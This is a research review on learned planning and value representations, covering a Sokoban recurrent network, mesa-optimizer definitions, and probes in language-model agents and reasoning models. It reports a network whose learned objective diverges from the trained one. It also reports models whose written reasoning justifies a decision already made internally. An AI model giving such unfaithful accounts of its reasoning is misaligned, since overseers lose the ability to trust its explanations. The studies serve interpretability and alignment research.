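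Suppose a box is at the left end of an empty row and its target is at the right end. The first layers detect both and activate a few squares to the right of the box and a few to the left of the target, all in a "right" channel. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy the activation to the next square in line. One kind extends the path forwards from the box and the other backwards from the target, until the two ends meet.

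To let a path turn a corner towards the target, other kernels pass activation from, say, the "right" channel to the "down" channel on a neighbouring square. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path normally continues straight and turns only when it can't go further.

The kernels contain part of a transition model. Pushing a box right moves it one square, and the kernel for that direction moves activation by one square. The model is incomplete because the kernels are the same everywhere and don't include the walls. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers to the path channels, which stops a path from growing through them.

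Negative activations also remove paths that turn out to be blocked. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, but it turned later and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread from the wall back along the path towards the junction, weakening the straight option until the turn took over. The new path eventually connected with the one from the box.

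When the team forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, including competition between directions.

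That competition determines which way a box goes. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains active. The team built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the team removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

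Other channels convert the box routes into a path for the agent, which has to stand behind a box to push it. A final group selects the agent's next step.

To measure how much the network depends on its 59 path channels, the team replaced their contents with what the network computes in a single step, which removes anything built up over earlier moves. This lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Replacing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

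Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of inhibition, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. But all five networks have the same architecture, in which information crosses the board most easily by moving from square to square, so a transformer trained on Sokoban might plan quite differently.

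### Which value is it?

Let A(x,d) be the activation for pushing a box in direction d from square x. It looks like an action value Q(s,a), since each direction has its own activation and the largest one determines the direction chosen. The activation also falls when a direction leads to a dead end, and information about later squares spreads back to earlier ones, as value does in the Bellman identity.

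The three encodings still fit A(x,d) poorly. An action value belongs to the present state, but x is usually a square that no box has reached yet, so A(x,d) is closer to Q(s',a), an action value for a predicted state. However, x is only one square, not a full state. Whether pushing a box right from x is wise also depends on where the other boxes are and whether the agent can get behind this one. The maps reflect these facts only to the extent that other parts of the network have influenced them.

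The activations also predict which pushes will happen more than they measure how good each push would be. A proper action value exists for every square, including squares the box will never visit, but the path channels have low activations on most unused squares, even where a push would do no harm. A high activation predicts that a box will pass through the square in a certain direction, so it resembles the expected visits in a successor representation. The network computes these predictions anew for each level, whereas a successor representation stores them.

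The path channels differ most clearly from a value in that they leave out the step cost. A route with six more pushes loses at least 0.6 more reward, and a correct value would include this loss. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because that route finishes growing sooner. If both ends of a path grow by one square per round, a route of 7 squares closes after 4 rounds and a route of 13 after 7. By then, the shorter route has begun to suppress the longer one.

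The team separated the effect of length from that of speed in a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They started the network with both routes drawn to two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, but the longer route arrived with a higher activation and won. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the shorter one won. So the route that connected first or most strongly won, regardless of its total length.

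This result comes from a single level with an artificial starting state, where even a genuine value estimate might be wrong. But it agrees with the kernels, which pass activation along without subtracting anything for each step.

The network's value head computes an ordinary state value. The team thinks this head probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would explain why probes for V(s) worked so well on this network. The length of the plan therefore affects the state value, but the network doesn't use that value to choose the route.

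### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues said in the title of their paper's first version that they had found a transition model and a value function. In later text, they more carefully describe similarities to a Q function, another name for action values. In their conference slides, they list "sort of a value function" as a finding and, directly below it, call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

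This goes against the same group's low-confidence conclusion in 2024 that the network does not search. Taufeeque and colleagues had used a probe to look for a value for each plan and had not found one. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had never seen it hold two plans at once. They later saw it do so in a level with two equal routes, and inhibition between directions gives it a way to choose between them. If the strength of a path counts as its value, the network meets their definition of search, which allows partial plans.

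It is less clear whether the network meets the four-part definition of generate-and-evaluate search. It has candidates, at least briefly, when two routes for a box are active at the same time. It has predicted outcomes in a limited form, because a path lists the squares a box will cross, but nobody has found a representation of the whole resulting board. It also has selection, because removing the inhibition stops it from choosing a route.

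It is doubtful that the Sokoban network has a separate evaluator, because the same activation serves as the path and as its score. In MuZero, a separate network scores the predicted states, so a researcher could in principle replace it and keep the predictions. The Sokoban network arguably still applies a common standard, because its kernels are the same on every square and strengths are therefore comparable between routes. That standard is whether a path has connected and how strongly, so paths that are stronger because they are straighter or were drawn earlier have an advantage unrelated to their outcomes.

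A different description treats the whole process as value spreading over a map. On this reading, the network resembles a value iteration network: targets and boxes are sources of positive activation, obstacles are sources of negative activation, and the inhibition between directions acts as the maximum operation. No part of the network would then need to compare two complete plans.

An earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, makes this reading more plausible. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that was trained on solved 9 × 9 mazes and also worked on a 33 × 33 one. The network appears to mark the start and the goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spread both marks through the corridors. The marks pass a junction only after all but one of its branches have been filled in. Each maze has only one route between any two points,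 so there are no alternative solutions to compare, yet the network discards wrong branches much as the Sokoban network does. The paper calls the result "technically a learned optimizer", but one whose range of goals is so limited that it is of little use for studying more capable ones.

Spreading does not explain everything the Sokoban network does. Value iteration updates all the options at a junction together, whereas this network follows one branch until it hits a wall, then goes back and tries the other. This resembles depth-first search, a standard algorithm that follows one branch to its end before trying the next. Depth-first search needs no evaluator beyond a check for whether it has reached the goal. A network that worked this way would fail the four-part definition because it accepts the first route that works, but most computer scientists would still say that it searches.

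Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an objective that the network explicitly represents. The most natural candidate is connecting each box to a target. The network represents the targets, and its kernels favour paths that reach them, but no one has found a single number that measures how well a whole plan meets this objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" therefore fits if a rule for growing and strengthening paths counts as an explicit objective, which the definition doesn't settle.

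The network does illustrate the concern behind the term. Training rewarded short solutions, but the network learned to prefer routes that connect early. The two criteria agree on ordinary levels because short routes normally connect first, but they conflicted when the team planted a half-finished long route. The team points out that the difference is harmless here. They could find it only because they knew the mechanism well enough to design the right level.

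Changing the rewards could show more directly whether the path channels carry values. Every target in Sokoban is worth the same, so among routes that reach a target, only length can affect the score. Researchers could train the same design on levels where a red target gives a reward of 5 and a blue one gives 1, then measure the strength of the paths to both before the competition between them ends. If path strength rose with the reward, even for the route the network rejects, the case for an evaluator would be much better. If both paths were equally strong and the network chose red by some other means, the path channels would be maps of feasible routes.

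The hardest decisions in Sokoban, which box to move first and which target each box should go to, also remain unexplained. A mistake in either can ruin a level even when each individual route looks fine. The team can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, and small changes such as moving the agent by one square sometimes alter the plan for no apparent reason. If the network compares whole plans by their outcomes anywhere, it would most likely do so when making these choices.

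## What do language models score?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its state is all the text so far, including the user's question, and its actions are the tokens it could write next. If a correct final answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and rewards are not discounted for delay, then V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing as it usually does, will answer correctly.

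Researchers can read estimates of this probability from the activations of many language models. They have also found scores that rank an agent's possible actions, but the agents often choose lower-ranked actions. The best case for search comes from models that reason in writing, because they can use a score for the current text to evaluate one candidate after another.

### Will the answer be right?

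Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to estimate V(s) from the activations at one layer. Much like a critic, the probe learns by minimising the squared differences between its estimates at successive tokens, and between its last estimate and the actual reward. They then applied the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer.

To find out how many activations the probe needed, Xu and colleagues removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The estimates stayed about as good with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the neurons behind these remaining inputs value neurons, and point out that so few could suffice in principle because the probability being estimated is a single number.

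The estimates are not very accurate at this early point. Across four small models and two sets of questions, the probe scored a question the model went on to answer correctly above one it got wrong in 67% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the length of the question alone gave 62%. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They tested four layers separately, and the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Accuracy was 37.0% for the least sensitive layer and 1.2% for the most sensitive. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%.

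They describe this evidence as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may simply have very large activations, which a network can depend on for many purposes. They also found that zeroing value neurons hardly affected the recall of facts. This suggests that the neurons have a special connection with reward, but the shortness of factual answers could also explain it. Damage that spoils one token in 200 would leave 98.5% of three-token answers intact, but only 22% of 300-token solutions.

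Even if these neurons carry V(s), the fall in accuracy does not show that the model compares options. A model that used V(s) only to decide how carefully to work or when to stop would also lose accuracy without it.

Xu and colleagues built a search around such scores. They trained another probe to predict how much each new paragraph changes V(s). At every paragraph break, a program had the model write four candidate paragraphs and kept the one with the highest score. Average accuracy for three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a paragraph at random. As with chess networks, choosing among several actions by scoring their results worked better than following the policy directly, but a program outside the model made the comparison.

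*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) uses a similar score only for training. A probe predicts the model's average reward on a question from the model's activations and its uncertainty about each token. The prediction serves as the baseline in reinforcement learning, so there is no need to train a separate critic as large as the model.

Some of those activations come from the model's answer, and a baseline that depends on the answer would bias the update. Choi and colleagues therefore have the model answer each question twice and use the activations from each answer to predict the baseline for the other. A version that used each answer's own activations scored 40.7% on a group of maths tests, compared with 50.1% for the full method. Like a critic, the probe is not used while the model writes an answer.

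### Learning by trial and error within a prompt

A language model can also learn values from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, play a simplified two-step task. The model first chose left or right, which determined which of two further choices it faced, and only the second choice brought a reward. Nothing in the task was random. The model often worked out the best strategy from a record of earlier rounds in its prompt. A version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

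The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then compared the features with the action values and prediction errors of a Q-learning agent. The feature that best matched the prediction error, with a correlation of 0.58, was in layer 34 of 80. When they switched it off, the model played worse and less like a Q-learner. In a grid task, Llama had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents. Switching off four such features made its predictions less accurate, while switching off unrelated features made little difference.

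Prediction errors are a means of learning from experience, so these results favour stored values, which Llama updates as it reads, over values computed from predicted outcomes. But Demircan and colleagues did not include a planner among the models they fitted to Llama's choices. Q-learning fitted those choices better than a model that uses only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeats past actions. A planner should also fit better than both, and an unexpected reward would contradict its predictions too. The team ran versions of the task in which the rewards or the transitions changed midway, which can separate planners from Q-learners, but they used these runs to collect varied activations, not to test for planning.

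They also found features that closely matched a successor representation when the model read a random walk through 15 connected points with no rewards. So the model may store predictions of where a process leads as well as values.

Xu and colleagues later found paragraph-by-paragraph signals that resemble these prediction errors, but the signals appear while a model solves a maths problem, long before any reward could arrive.

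### Agents that act against their own scores

Language models can act as agents by writing commands to a program or website. When such an agent makes a bad move, it may have failed to evaluate its options, or it may have evaluated them and not used the result. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by testing GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

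In one task, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has discovered so far. A linear probe scores the four possible moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. In the other task, WebShop, the agent looks for a product that meets a customer's request on a simulated shopping site. There the probe uses the activations at two product codes in the prompt to predict which click would lead to a higher reward. In both tasks, the activations come from before the model writes anything.

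Adding up the results that Luo and colleagues report gives the following rates.

| Task and model | Agent chose the better action | Probe chose it | Probe right, agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
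| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

In WebShop, the agents chose the better product about as often as a coin toss would. This is partly because the researchers kept only cases where the model did not always click the same product when asked repeatedly.

The probes for the two tasks learned different kinds of value. In the grid, the target was

−d(s′, g)

where s′ is the cell a move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route between them on the map as the agent knows it. Luo and colleagues treat this as the value of an action, but it is a successor-state value. Because every move costs the same, a linear probe can't distinguish the two. In WebShop the target was a real action value. The researchers had the model click a product and finish the task 40 times, then averaged the rewards.

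A successful probe therefore doesn't show how the model computes its scores. In the grid, the model might represent the cell each move leads to and evaluate that cell, or it might map features of the grid directly to a score for each direction. In WebShop, it might predict what follows the click, or it might only detect that a listing fits the customer's request. Counting the words shared by the listing and the request was enough to rank products fairly well.

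Another result from the grid favours successor values. A linear probe on the same activations could predict the distance to the goal from every open cell, including cells where a known obstacle forces a detour. This looks more like the map of values in a value iteration network than four stored scores.

But the probe may be computing some of the ranking itself. It was trained on correct distances, and in two of the models another probe could recover the known map from the same activations with at least 96% of cells correct. On such a small grid, a linear probe might be able to derive much of the ranking from the map. It would then be right where the agent was wrong because the probe had computed the ranking and the model had not. Luo and colleagues compared their probe with a count of steps that ignores obstacles. A stricter control would train the same probe directly on the map.

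The interventions had mixed results. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction barely changed the agents' choices, but a direction that is good for reading a value may not be one the network uses. Suppose that whenever going right becomes better, one number in the activations rises by 1 and another, noisier number rises by 3. A probe may rely on the first number while later layers use the second. Pushing along the probe's direction would then change the probe's reading but not the agent's choice.

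Luo and colleagues therefore learned their edits from natural differences. For the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. They recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in activations, Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ BΔv

To favour a move, they multiplied B by the desired change in values and added the result to the activations. For WebShop, they used the differences between pairs of products. These edits shifted the agents' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers, but random edits of the same size did not.

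The team then used the probe to select which action to favour and applied the edits during play. The share of grids that the smaller Qwen model solved rose from 14% to 30%. GPT-OSS went from 58% to 64% and the larger Qwen model from 59% to 68%, but with only 100 grids, chance could explain part of these two gains. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models. The larger Qwen model improved most, from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the improvement in the grid may have come from the surrounding program, which replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the legal move that the probe ranked highest.

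The successful edits may not represent values. Blocking a cell changes the map as well as the distances, so an edit learned from such pairs might instead represent the fact that the way is blocked, which a reactive policy would also use. If the scores are real, these agents have something close to an evaluator for several outcomes, but their choices often don't follow it, so the selection step of a search is missing or unreliable.

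### Planning one word ahead of time

Some language models represent a word before they write it and adjust the earlier words to fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning. Under their definition, the representation must cause the model both to write the word later and to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

One of their prompts begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, features for "accountant" were already active at that point, and they raised the probability of "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably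 chose "an" where it was needed, and the smallest models always chose "a".

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. In the larger models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models hardly adjusted the earlier words in that line to prepare for it. Under the intervention, a model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the words it had written with the intervention applied.

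These experiments find look-ahead but no evidence of search. The features for "accountant" affect the choice of article, but there is no evidence that the model also represents "bookkeeper" and picks the noun with the higher score. The models were also fairly small, and planning increased with model size.

Reading future content from activations establishes even less. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning if a decoder can recover what the model is going to write. From a small Llama model, the decoder recovered about as much of the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens would reveal. In Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the next paragraph was barely readable before the line break that precedes it. Hanna and Ameisen object to this kind of criterion because a model that always wrote the same word would meet it without planning.

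### Searching in writing

A model that reasons in writing can spread a search over many forward passes. Writing token a always turns the state s into s followed by a, so without immediate rewards or discounting

Q(s,a) = V(s followed by a)

The value of an action is therefore the state value one token later, and the value of a longer candidate, such as a proposed answer, is the state value after its last token. A model facing the two doors could write that left leads to room A, score the text at that point, then do the same for right. It would not need to hold scores for both doors in a single state. The same weights process every token, so one evaluator can score any number of candidates, and the fixed number of layers no longer limits the depth of the search. Activations from earlier tokens also remain available, so the model could compare the two scores when it writes its choice.

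These scores are harder to interpret because a model can write down a candidate and later abandon it. Suppose a model has just written a wrong answer but will notice and correct the mistake 80% of the time. V(s) is then 0.8. If the model had instead written a correct answer that it would keep 95% of the time, V(s) would be 0.95. A probe for the correctness of the answer should give nearly 0 for the wrong answer and nearly 1 for the correct one, while a probe for V(s) should give about 0.8 and 0.95.

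A low score could prompt the model to try something else. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as returning from the current state of a problem to an earlier one. In written reasoning, it often begins with a word like "Wait".

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a score that influences backtracking in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 300 invented conversations in which the assistant has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". In the part of each conversation where the assistant knew the rule, they compared the activations just after a paragraph satisfied it with those just before. The average difference gave them a direction that should represent being on the right track.

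When the model solved competition maths problems, its reading along this direction fell sharply just before it backtracked. Pushing the activations up along the direction made backtracking less common, and pushing them down made it more common. The reading was also higher for working code than for code with errors.

But the reading doesn't only forecast success. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word. When the researchers told these copies to use that word in variable names, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when the researchers raised the reading. So following a habit that training rewarded can make a model more confident about an unrelated task.

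Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) got similar results with three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Each time a model proposed an answer, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and took the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. Adding this difference just after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a word like "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. A direction fitted to backtracking had much less effect on the confidence ratings, as one would expect if confidence influences backtracking rather than the reverse.

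Cheng and colleagues caution that a model may not normally use this direction as strongly as their edits do. Models also sometimes stop when they are not confident, after writing that they have already spent a long time on the problem.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, studied written search in a much simpler setting. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle of combining six numbers to reach a target. The model learned from a search program's written records, which included an explicit command for going back. Probes could predict whether the numbers on hand could still produce the target without going back, and whether the final answer would be correct. But pushing along the probes' directions did not make the model solve more puzzles. In one of the best results, it corrected five answers and spoiled three across 256 puzzles.

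This failure is weak evidence against an internal evaluator, because adding the same vector at every step should make all the model's positions look better, which doesn't help it tell good from bad. A better test is whether the edits change when the model backtracks, as they did for Jiang and colleagues. In the number puzzle, the edits changed how often the model backtracked, but not in a way that improved its reasoning.

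### Checking one answer or comparing several

Most of the backtracking that Cheng and colleagues observed did not involve competing answers. In 84% to 89% of attempts at a problem, their models proposed only one distinct answer and repeated it about five to nine times on average before stopping. In these attempts, the model is checking a single answer until its confidence is high enough. It could still be searching over methods or intermediate steps, which a count of final answers would miss.

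The attempts with several distinct answers are better for testing whether a model compares answers. Like the agent at the two doors, a model that compares should give up a doubtful answer sooner when the text already contains a better one.

Written reasoning can also mislead readers about when a model makes a choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool. Pushing the model's activations along a direction they had identified reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of arguing against it. A list of options in the text may therefore look like a search even when the model had already made the choice.

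A model can also revise a choice without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through repeated internal steps instead of text. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another in 32% of cases. Its answers were more accurate in these cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model may have searched, but a system that slowly gathers evidence for all the options at once would show the same reversals.

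Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing for comparison. They gave the model a list of items to choose from and raised the value reading on one of them, but the model did not choose that item more often. They conclude that the reading reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is. However, the items came from the user, and the model had not yet considered any of them in writing. A stronger test would let the model write out and assess two candidates, then change the reading at the end of one assessment and see which candidate the model picks.
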